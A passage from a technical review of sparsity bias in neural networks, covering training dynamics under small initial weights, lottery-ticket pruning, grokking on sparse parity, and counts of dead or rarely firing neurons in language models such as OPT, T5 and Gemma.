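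The number of distinct neurons in these networks does fall, because 200 different neurons become duplicates along a few directions. But this happens while the network's output is still close to zero, before it has learned anything.

Infinitely small initial weights can also leave a network with too few directions to fit the data. Suppose the inputs are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with targets of 1, 0.5 and 1. Two neurons can fit these points exactly, as ReLU(0.5 − x) + 2·ReLU(x). But for a neuron that fires on all three inputs, the x-terms in D cancel, leaving only the bias term. Any neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and fires on at least one input ends up firing on all three and turning towards the bias direction, so together these neurons compute a constant. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start equally large, the neurons with negative outgoing weights turn the other way until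 they no longer fire on any input. Training stops when the network's output reaches the best constant, about 0.83, because every neuron's gradient is zero there.

Maennel and colleagues describe this problem for any data set with positive targets and inputs close enough to zero. They point out that realistic initial weights are small but not infinitely small, so some neurons still fire on only part of the data when the loss begins to fall, and those neurons can grow later.

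Even so, groups of aligned neurons don't always separate when they should. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that the output of one network with two inputs stays close to that of a single ReLU neuron for a whole phase of training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) cites it for cases where groups fail to split.

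Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, identify which neurons stay small in two-class classification with a slightly smoothed ReLU. They prove that, as the initial weights approach zero, each neuron either lines up with one of the directions of fastest growth or remains negligibly small compared with the neurons that do. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's width. Until the weights reach ordinary size, the network behaves much like one with a single neuron per direction.

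Tsoy and Konstantinov analyze later training only for data with an XOR-like pattern, in which the class depends on whether two features agree. Their analysis relies on an assumption that they checked by experiment. For such data, the preference for few features grows stronger as the loss approaches zero. They suggest that networks with very low training loss may therefore be harder to adapt to new tasks, and their experiments with paired MNIST and CIFAR-10 images supported this.

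### From one saddle to the next

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) combines these ideas with the saddles that a wide network inherits from narrower ones. In this account, the loss falls in steps. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle at which it computes a narrower network's function. It leaves along an invariant set with one or a few more effective neurons and approaches the next saddle. This continues until the network fits the data.

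This helps explain why training ends at one size rather than another, which the existence of stationary points alone doesn't explain. The network passes through the sizes in increasing order and stops at the first one that fits the data, or earlier if training ends on a plateau.

The saddles and invariant sets also exist when the units are convolutional filters or attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) instead of neurons. But training follows the path from saddle to saddle only if something grows much faster than the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham use partly heuristic arguments to analyse this growth for gradient flow in two kinds of two-layer network, and find that the faster growth has a different cause in each.

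In linear networks, the difference comes from the data. All neurons grow together, and they grow fastest along the strongest pattern in the data, as in the two-slope example. Each neuron's vector of incoming weights becomes a multiple of the others, so the weight matrix has rank one even though no neuron is idle.

In networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights, such as attention without softmax, the differences between units come from their initial weights. A simplified model of their growth is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a unit. If two units start at 0.0011 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at about t = 908, when the second is still only about 0.011, so a 10% lead has grown to a factor of about 92. If the growth were dv/dt = v, the lead would have stayed at 10%. These networks therefore end up with a few large units, while the rest stay near zero.

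Both kinds of network can have an effective width of one, but searching for small weights would reveal the surplus units only in the second kind.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained linear and ReLU versions of small fully connected and convolutional networks, along with a quadratic network and linear attention. All six plateaued at a solution that one unit could express and then reached one that needed two. The effects of width and data also matched the theory. Extra neurons hardly changed the loss curve of a linear network, but extra heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because with more heads the largest initial weights were closer together. When all the patterns in the data were equally strong, the linear network had only its first plateau, while attention still had several. Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both.

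Tanh networks are an exception. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so small neurons line up as they do in a linear network. But once they grow, two tanh neurons with proportional weights no longer compute the same function up to scale, so the network need not stay at an effective width of one. The same argument should apply to GELU. These networks can still train in stages, as in the plateau that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues saw with 500 tanh neurons in 2021.

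Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, model recruitment as an explicit procedure. Neurons that haven't yet grown (which they call "dormant", in a different sense from Sokar and colleagues) turn towards the direction in which they would be most useful, until one becomes active. The active neurons then adjust to minimize the loss, and the cycle repeats. Kunin and colleagues prove that this procedure matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks as the initial weights approach zero. For quadratic networks trained on modular addition, it predicts that the network learns waves of different frequencies in order of their strength in the target.

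Less is certain about deep ReLU networks. Bantzis and colleagues study only how such a network leaves the origin. They prove that, along the fastest escape path, a single direction dominates the weight matrices of the later layers. In layer ℓ, this direction is stronger than any other by a factor of about ℓ^(1/4), which is only 2 in the sixteenth layer. ReLU has little effect in these layers, so their active neurons are nearly duplicates. The earliest layers can keep more directions, and in one example the first layer has rank two. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later stages of training add further directions.

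### Large initial weights and lazy training

Gradual recruitment requires neurons to change a lot, but in a very wide network they may hardly need to change. Suppose m copies of the one-neuron example start with random weights of typical size 1, and the network adds their outputs and divides by √m. To raise the network's slope by 1, each weight has to change by only about 0.5/√m, which is 5% of its typical size with 100 neurons and 0.5% with 10,000. The neurons therefore stay about as large and as different from one another as they were at the start. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. If the network divides by m instead of √m, each weight has to change by about half its typical size, regardless of the network's width.

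In *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) map out when each behaviour occurs. They measure how far the incoming weights move relative to their initial size. They prove that, as the width approaches infinity, this relative change shrinks to zero for some initial scales and grows without limit for others.

Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on four data points. With the √m scaling, the neurons ended up almost where they had started, and the learned curve was rather jagged. When the network's initial output was much smaller, the neurons that contributed most gathered in a few directions, and the curve was made up of straight lines. Luo and colleagues call this condensation. It grew stronger as they widened the network to a million neurons, and they also saw it on MNIST. They didn't prove that it must occur.

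Their map also covers standard ways of choosing initial weights. For infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, the He and LeCun methods lead to lazy training, and the Xavier method lies on the boundary, so ordinary initial weights don't automatically produce condensation. But real networks have finite width and don't follow gradient flow, and Bantzis and colleagues list other ways out of the lazy regime, including large learning rates, strong gradient noise and weight decay. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) reports that condensation is very common outside the lazy regime and that the layers of three-layer ReLU networks follow a similar map.

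A lazy network can still have sparse activations if it starts with them. In *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study neurons that fire only if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. With standard normal weights, an input of length 1 and a threshold of 2, about 2.3% of the neurons fire at the start. Training a wide enough network moves the weights and thresholds so little that this share stays about the same throughout, so the sparsity comes from the initialization.

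### How the initial scale selects a solution

In the two-slope example, the network eventually recruits the weak neuron because it can't fit the data without it. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the network may never recruit a given neuron. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows how the scale of the initial weights affects which of these solutions a diagonal linear network learns.

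Suppose the network has two neurons and only one training example, with inputs of 2 and 1 and a target of 1. Any slopes p₁ and p₂ with 2p₁ + p₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. If each neuron starts with w₁ = c and w₂ = 0, the network initially computes the zero function, whatever c is. Under gradient flow, the slope for an input of size x is

p = (c²/2) · sinh(2xR)

where R is the total error accumulated over training. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. R increases until the network fits the example, which gives these final slopes:

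| Initial w₁ | First slope | Second slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 0.4998 | 0.0004 |

If w₁ starts large, only w₂ changes noticeably, so each slope grows in proportion to its input and the network uses both neurons. If w₁ starts small, both weights have to grow, and each increases the other's growth rate. The first slope then grows so much faster than the second that it fits the example almost alone.

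This is a clear case of sparsity bias because the solution with two working neurons fits just as well, training uses no noise or weight decay, and only the initial scale changes the outcome. The sparse solution also has the smaller sum of absolute slopes, 0.5 compared with 0.6. L2 regularization penalizes the same sum in these networks, so small initial weights and weight decay can favour the same solutions.

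Woodworth and colleagues give a full analysis for diagonal linear networks of any depth and find that width also affects the transition. In experiments, they observe a similar transition in matrix factorization and multilayer nonlinear networks.

### Neurons that help only with the search

Neurons that a network no longer needs after training may still have been necessary for learning. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study sparse parity, where each of D inputs is 1 or −1 and the target is the product of k of them. A tanh network needs only a number of neurons proportional to k if we already know which k inputs matter, but a network in training has to find those inputs.

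In Singh and colleagues' model of learning, each gradient measurement can be wrong by up to τ, and the first layer can't change if all its measured gradients are zero. If the initial neurons have too little variety, every gradient may be too small to detect, so learning never starts. They measure this variety by how many dimensions are needed to approximate the neurons' outputs. They also call this measure effective width, but it differs from the number of neurons left after merging duplicates. For parity, a suitable version has to grow roughly as D^(k−1)·τ². With D = 100, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, that is about 100, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

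Better measurements can make up for less variety. If τ² is inversely proportional to the number of new examples, using ten times as many examples reduces the required variety to about a tenth.

These results apply to a simplified learner and a particularly hard task, but they weaken the argument that if training ends with a small network, a small network would have been enough to learn the task. Şimşek and colleagues' imitation experiment supports the same conclusion, since networks barely wider than the task required often failed to learn it.

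### Muon and the order of learning

The optimizer can also remove the delays that make recruitment gradual. Muon does this by making its updates about equally strong in all directions. In the two-slope network, a simplified version of Muon moves every weight by the same amount per step until its slope reaches the target. The weights have to grow to 1 for the strong slope but only to about 0.32 for the weak one, so the network learns the weak slope in about a third of the time it takes to learn the strong one. Under gradient flow, the weak slope took about eight times as long as the strong one to reach half its target.

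*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) discusses this reversal in linear networks and proves a related result for linear attention. The attention heads grow one at a time under gradient flow but all at once under simplified Muon, where training doesn't pass near the saddles. The proof requires initial weights already aligned with the patterns in the data.

They also compared solutions that fitted the training data equally well. Their linear network had to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output through a shared layer of 64 neurons, but saw only some of the pairings during training. The underlying task had four dimensions. With SGD, the shared layer ended up with a rank of about four, and the network also handled the pairings it hadn't seen. With simplified Muon, the rank was much higher, and the network failed on most new pairings. The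 layer is linear, so a rank of four means four neurons would have been enough. Both networks had the same function space, so it can't explain why only one ended up with a low rank.

A small Transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 gave a similar result. With SGD, one attention head contributed more than the other, and the network could also count in a new step size, −2. With Muon, the network used the heads more equally and did poorly on steps of −2.

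Learning the strongest pattern first can help or hurt. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to MNIST images whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than those trained with Muon on images without the pixel. When it was bright, the SGD networks favoured the pixel and did worse. All these experiments are small, and none measured how many neurons in ReLU or GELU layers go unused. But they show that gradual recruitment depends on the optimizer, which matters for current language models because some, such as DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon.

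Adam should also weaken the delays, because it speeds up weights with small gradients. If slow recruitment were the main reason for unused filters in image networks, Adam should leave fewer of them than SGD, but Mehta and colleagues found that it leaves more. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also saw the number of inactive filters jump early in training, so many of those filters had been active at first. Small initial weights can explain sparse solutions in the networks where researchers have varied the initial scale, but they probably don't explain the unused filters in these image networks.

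## What pruning and lottery tickets show

Engineers can often prune a trained network by deleting 90% of its weights, then restore its accuracy with some further training. This suggests that a much smaller network could have done the same task. The lottery ticket hypothesis is the stronger claim that a small part of the network could have learned the task by itself, starting from the same initial weights.

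### How to find a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure:

1. Give the network random initial weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values.
5. Train the reduced network, then repeat steps 3 to 5 until it is small enough.

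Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. The list of weights that remain is called the mask. Frankle and Carbin call the reduced network a winning ticket if, when trained from its initial weights, it reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. They hypothesize that every dense network (one with all its connections) contains a winning ticket from the start.

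The smallest network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" is Lenet, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and learns to classify MNIST digits. The other networks learn CIFAR-10. With 21% of its weights, Lenet reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) in 38% fewer steps than the full network. With 13.5%, its test accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6%, the two were about equal.

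| Network | Weights before pruning | Smallest share that kept full accuracy | Special conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenet | 266,000 | about 3.6% | none |
| Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 | 1.7 to 4.3 million | about 2% | none |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 1.5% | learning rate rises slowly at the start |
| ResNet-20 | about 270,000 | 11.8% | the same, and a lower learning rate |

The initial weights mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin kept Lenet's mask but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21% of the weights were left. With the original initial weights, accuracy didn't fall below that level until only 2.9% were left. The name "lottery ticket" comes from the view that a large network contains many subnetworks, or tickets, and that a few of them happen to have good starting weights.

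### Larger networks need a head start

With ordinary learning rates, the procedure fails in larger networks. A pruned ResNet-50 retrained from its initial weights reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network. It reached 73.4% with the same connections and new random weights, and 73.1% with randomly chosen connections, so neither the choice of connections nor the initial weights helped much.

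Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues solved this in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) by resetting the remaining weights to their values from shortly after training began, which they call rewinding. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), they found that a delay of about 500 of 63,000 steps is enough for ResNet-20, and five of 90 epochs (passes through the training data) for ResNet-50.

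They also investigated why the delay helps. They trained two copies of a pruned network from the same weights but with different random batches, then measured the error at points on the straight line between the two results. If the error rises along the line, gradient noise has led the copies to separate solutions. At the most extreme levels of pruning, networks matched the original's accuracy only if they started from weights late enough in training for the error to stay flat. By then, early training has determined which region of parameter space the network will end in, so a rewound ticket's starting weights reflect that training as well as a lucky initialization.

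Many of the removed weights were surplus. Frankle and colleagues could prune VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at random to about 17% of its weights without losing accuracy. With careful pruning and rewinding, they could reach about 1.2%. For the much smaller ResNet-20, the limits were 80% and 13.4%.

### Does a winning ticket imply a sparsity bias?

Pruning can use the trained weights to find a small subnetwork that is enough for the task, but this doesn't by itself show that training favoured that subnetwork all along. Frankle and Carbin suggest something similar when they conjecture that "SGD seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork", though they say they haven't tested it.

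Lottery-ticket masks remove individual weights rather than whole neurons. In Lenet, each neuron kept roughly its layer's average share of incoming weights. With 3.5% of weights left, a neuron in the first hidden layer still has about 27 of its 784 inputs. Outgoing weights were less evenly spread, at least with Adam. A neuron in that layer would keep three or four of its 100 outgoing weights on average, so a few neurons may have lost all of theirs and stopped affecting the output. A winning ticket therefore has high weight sparsity, but it isn't necessarily a subnetwork in the sense that matters for sparsity bias.

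The trained weights contain some information about which connections matter. When Frankle and Carbin pruned the smallest weights before any training, the resulting network performed worse than one with the usual mask, chosen after training, and new random weights. They also found that the weights in a winning ticket had moved further during training than the others. As they point out, pruning by size may produce this pattern by itself, so it doesn't show that training concentrates on a chosen subnetwork. Suppose the initial weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and training adds an independent standard normal change to each. The 20% of weights that end up largest in magnitude will typically have changed about 1.7 times as much as the rest, even though the changes are random.

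The last step, which infers that training was heading toward a sparse solution because the trained network can be pruned, is the weakest. Suppose a network with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, always receives two equal inputs and is trained to output their shared value, so the weights must sum to 1. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, gradient descent changes both by the same amount and stops at 0.55 and 0.45. If the smaller weight is then removed and the other is reset to 0.2 and retrained, it goes to 1 and the fit is perfect, so half the network was a winning ticket in terms of accuracy. But the first round of training moved away from that solution, raising the second weight's share of the output from a third to 45%, and the network became sparse only because the experimenter pruned it.

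### Pruning whole filters

Some pruning methods remove entire filters, which is much closer to sparsity bias. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared fine-tuning the weights that survived pruning with training the smaller network from new random weights, for more epochs because each step took less computation. Training from scratch usually worked at least as well. A ResNet-34 with some of its filters removed reached 72.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 73.0% from scratch, compared with 73.3% for the full network. In the paper's filter-pruning tests on CIFAR-10, restoring the original initial weights gave no advantage over new random ones at either of two learning rates.

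So a smaller architecture was nearly enough, but training the large one wasn't necessary to find good weights for it. It could still be useful for finding good layer widths. Liu and colleagues tried a method that penalizes the absolute size of the batch normalization scales γ during training and then removes the filters with the smallest ones. When it removed 60% of the filters in VGG-16, the widths it chose differed little between five runs:

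| Layers of VGG-16 | Original width | Average width after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 and 6 | 256 | 251 to 255 |
| 7 | 256 | 226 |
| 8 | 512 | 217 |
| 9 to 13 | 512 | 48 to 120 |

The sharp change after the seventh layer occurs where Chen and colleagues saw the share of independent neurons fall, even though they merged similar neurons instead of pruning small ones. Both results suggest that VGG-16 is much too wide in its later layers for these tasks. Neither isolates the effect of the loss gradient, since one network had a penalty on γ and the other had weight decay. ResNets and DenseNets showed no such pattern, and the widths that pruning chose for them were often no better than narrowing every layer equally.

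*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes the comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch. It argues that Liu and colleagues used a poor learning-rate schedule for fine-tuning, and reports that with better schedules, filter-pruned networks beat those trained from scratch. If so, the inherited weights would have some value. That would show that the large network had learned something useful, but not that it had been getting rid of filters.

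### Why sparse networks are hard to train

Training a pruned network from scratch works less well when the pruning removes individual weights. Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the convolutional weights from ResNet-50, which then reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet with fine-tuning but only 74.9% when trained from scratch. The gap grows as pruning removes more weights.

Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, looked at the loss landscape behind this gap. They gradually pruned 80% of ResNet-50's weights while it trained, and lost almost no accuracy. They then used the final mask to train sparse networks from the start, with either the original initial weights or new ones. Both versions were clearly worse than the pruned network.

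A good solution with that mask evidently exists, and the training loss fell all the way along the straight line to it from either sparse starting point, with no barrier in between. But the loss stayed almost flat for a long stretch before dropping, so the gradient at the start had only a small component in that direction.

The bad solutions were harder to leave. On the straight line from the solution trained from scratch to the pruned one, the loss rose about as high as in an untrained network. Evci and colleagues searched for curved paths between the two that used only the weights in the mask, and found none along which the loss kept falling. When they let the path use the removed weights as well, they consistently found curves with much lower loss, which fell nearly all the way. (A failed search doesn't prove that no sparse path exists, and they couldn't tell whether the bad solutions were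 minima or saddles.)

This counts against the idea that gradient descent readily favours sparse solutions. If good sparse solutions attracted it strongly, it should find them when the network is sparse from the start. Instead, it seems to need the extra weights to get there, much as Şimşek and colleagues' small networks needed extra neurons. A dense network might still move towards sparse solutions after it has found a good solution, but these experiments didn't test that.

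### Signs, masks and more recent work

More recent work suggests that what the sparse network lacks is mostly the right signs. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods that start dense, or use gradients from the missing weights, and end with 90% of the weights removed. They then kept each final mask and retrained the sparse network from different starting weights. These are the accuracies for one of the methods, AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse training:

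| Starting weights, all with the learned mask | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 70.6% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 74.0% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.9% |
| (Original AC/DC run) | 74.7% |

With random starting weights, the learned masks did about as well as a random one. The signs of the initial weights were no better than chance either, since about half of them changed during the original run, mostly in the first ten epochs. These early changes would also help to explain rewinding, which preserves whatever signs early training has already corrected.

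Gadhikar and colleagues tried to help sparse networks correct the signs of their weights by replacing each weight with a product of two, as in the one-neuron example. If the two factors start equal, their product is a square and can never become negative under gradient flow. Noise and weight decay both push the factors towards equal size, which favours sparsity but stops weights from changing sign. The researchers' method, Sign-In, counteracts this tendency by periodically making the factors unequal again without changing their product. It improved sparse training but still performed worse than methods that start dense. Gadhikar and colleagues also prove that no such rewriting of the weights can fully replace what dense training does.

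A mask also depends on the network it came from. Two networks may learn similar neurons in a different order, and a mask from one would then remove the wrong connections in the other. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained two dense networks, matched their neurons by comparing activity, and reordered one network's mask to fit the other. The reordered mask worked better than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, especially in wide networks. It still needed rewinding, and finding it requires training both dense networks first.

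Adnan and colleagues also found that a ticket ends up in the same low-loss region as the dense network it came from. The loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, after correcting for the way averaging the weights shrinks the neurons' activity. They cite earlier evidence that tickets largely relearn the pruned solution. A ticket thus seems to be partly a record of the solution that dense training found. In a sense, dense training does end near a sparse solution, but the dense network still used all its weights, and it took pruning to reach the sparse solution.

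Other papers have moved away from the idea of one lucky set of weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies toy models whose internal features are readable. In these models, a ticket preserves places in the initial network that are already close to the features the network will need, and dense training makes those places identifiable. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large enough random subset of the weights works reliably for one kind of reinforcement learning on language models. Those models had already gone through ordinary training, so this doesn't mean that a random sparse network could learn language from the start. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the lottery ticket phenomenon as well established, but finding tickets before training as still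 impractical.

### A sparse subnetwork takes over

The best evidence for sparsity bias in this area comes from an experiment that involved no pruning during training. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on sparse parity, the multiplication task that Singh and colleagues analysed. Only three of the 40 inputs were relevant, and the training set had only 1,000 examples. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 32 and weight decay of 0.01, applied as a penalty in the loss.

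The network soon classified all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. To see which neurons were responsible, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons from copies of the network, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and counted how few they could keep without changing any prediction. The count fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, three of the final networks needed 6 neurons and two needed 8.

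The few neurons that took over had been no larger than average until shortly before the jump, and then grew quickly. Those that had dominated during memorization shrank, and most of the 1,000 ended up close to zero, so the network lost whole neurons and not just individual weights. The earlier, dense solution already got every training example right, but training still replaced it with a sparse one, a comparison that pruning experiments lack.

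But the loss of neurons probably depended on weight decay. Merrill and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the correct answer and f(x) the output. An example contributes no gradient once its output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The network became sparse when nearly all examples had reached this point and weight decay was almost the only thing still changing the weights. Merrill and colleagues also attribute the change to weight decay. They saw similar results with a tenth as much, but report no run without weight decay.

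The network also didn't find the smallest solution. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three hidden inputs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues construct a version with six. They point out that four would work, but none of the five runs got down to four.

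## Unused and rarely used neurons in language models

Most of the networks in which researchers have seen neurons disappear are small, and many train on the same data many times. Language models are far larger and usually train on each piece of text only once or a few times. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer passes the vector that represents a token through a layer of hidden neurons (often about four times as many as the vector has entries) and adds the result back to the vector. Counts of unused neurons in language models refer to these hidden neurons.

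### What changes in a transformer

Before the feed-forward layer, most transformers apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector with d entries then always has length √d, so a ReLU neuron's pre-activation can never exceed √d·‖w‖ + b. If b is below −√d·‖w‖, the neuron is silent on every possible text. (Any learned scale and offset in the normalization have to be folded into w and b first.)

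Residual connections, which add a layer's output back to its input, tie neurons in different layers of ResNet-18 together. A transformer also has these connections, but its hidden neurons lie inside the feed-forward layer, so each can still vanish by itself.

Language models also never fit their training text perfectly, because the next word is often uncertain. They therefore don't normally reach the stage where weight decay is almost unopposed, which is when Merrill and colleagues' parity network became sparse.

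Many current models use gated neurons. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a version based on GELU. A SwiGLU neuron with gate weights g, input weights w and outgoing weights v adds

v · Swish(g·x) · (w·x)

to the token's vector. Swish(z) is about z/2 near zero, so if all three sets of weights are small, the contribution is a product of three small numbers.

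This changes the effect of weight decay. In a three-weight version of the one-neuron example, the loss is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − s)². If all three weights equal a small number w, the loss gradient makes each grow at a rate of about s·w², while L2 regularization shrinks it at a rate of λ·w. The weights grow only if w is above about λ/s, or 0.033 for s = 0.3 and λ = 0.01. With two weights, both rates are proportional to w, so even the smallest weights would grow because s is larger than λ. For a gated neuron, zero is therefore a local minimum under any amount of L2 regularization, however useful the neuron could be.

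The trap may be weaker in practice. AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which helps those weights grow faster than weight decay shrinks them. Also, if only w and v are small and the gate weights are of ordinary size, the gate acts like a fixed multiplier and the neuron behaves as in the two-weight example.

### Silent neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that is off outputs exactly zero. They counted a neuron as dead if it never fired on their sample, which included encyclopedia articles, Reddit posts, legal texts, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and code.

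In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

The 350-million-parameter model was the exception, with no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies layer normalization after the attention and feed-forward layers. This is only one model, but it suggests that a small design choice can matter as much as size.

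Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as individual words, and that these are few enough for some to have their own neurons in a large model. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each detected one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Later layers handle more abstract content, which is too varied for individual patterns to have their own neurons.

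Some of the silent neurons may detect something too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, but it would have fired about 9,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether neurons fired, so their counts don't distinguish these neurons from permanently dead ones. Comparing b with −√d·‖w‖ would identify some of the dead neurons from the weights alone.

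Random initial weights usually make a neuron fire on about half of its inputs, so training probably made most of these neurons inactive. But the counts come from finished models, so they don't show when or why this happened. Large optimizer steps, weight decay and gradient noise are possible causes.

### Few neurons per token

In Li and colleagues' T5 model, an average of 2.7% of neurons fired on a given token, ranging from 1.1% to 12% across layers. In ViT, a transformer for images, the average was 6.3%. Li and colleagues replaced ViT's usual GELU with ReLU to get activations of exactly zero, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

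They then tested whether the data caused this sparsity. Fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer of ViT fired when they gave all the training images random labels, and also when they replaced the images with random pixels. In a third test, they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the network never received the same example twice and could not memorize the data. About 10–20% of neurons in the middle layers fired, which was more than in the first two tests but still far below the 50% expected before training. Activations can therefore become sparse even when the data are meaningless and the network cannot fit them.

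Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training process, and they prove a result about its first step. With squared error, the rate at which the loss changes with neuron i's output aᵢ is

vᵢ · (f − y)

where vᵢ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, f is the network's output and y is the target. At the start, vᵢ is random and unrelated to the target or to the other neurons' outgoing weights. On average, only the neuron's own contribution to f remains, which gives aᵢ·‖vᵢ‖². This is positive whenever the neuron fires, so gradient descent tends to turn it down. A random contribution to the output is, on average, just an error to be removed. After the first step, vᵢ depends on the data and the proof no longer applies.

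The bias toward sparsity makes neurons fire less often, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from firing altogether. In T5, about 83 of the 3,072 hidden neurons in each layer (2.7%) fire on a given token, and different tokens activate different neurons. If every neuron fired independently on 2.7% of tokens, a 200-token passage would activate more than 99% of them at least once. In the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined neuron by neuron, 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens.

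A layer can therefore have high activation sparsity and still have full effective width. The neuron in OPT that detects "weather" is inactive on nearly every token, but it may be the only neuron in its layer that does so, and deleting it could change the output wherever the word occurs.

### Activation sparsity with more data and larger models

The activation function affects whether longer training makes a language model sparser. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using either ReLU or SiLU (also called Swish) in gated layers. For each token, they skipped the neurons that contributed least and tested how many they could skip before perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1%.

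With more training data, the ReLU models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, while the SiLU models needed a larger share. Both did about equally well on benchmarks, so training can produce a good model without making activations sparser. In a larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, the share of active neurons was approaching a limit of about 6.5%.

Models with squared ReLU also have very sparse activations. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zero activations in a 162-million-parameter model rose from about 50% to 82% during training, and that the share averages about 93% in Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B.

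Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured released models with gated GELU or SiLU neurons. For each token, they set the smallest activations to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's benchmark performance. Multiplying the remaining share by the layer's width gives the approximate number of neurons needed per token:

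| Model | Hidden neurons per layer | Share that can be zeroed | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,440 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,240 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,690 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,570 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 4,550 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 50% | 4,130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 |

The larger Gemma models can do without a larger share of their neurons on each token, but they need more neurons in total. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the width of T5. More neurons fired in the wider versions, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

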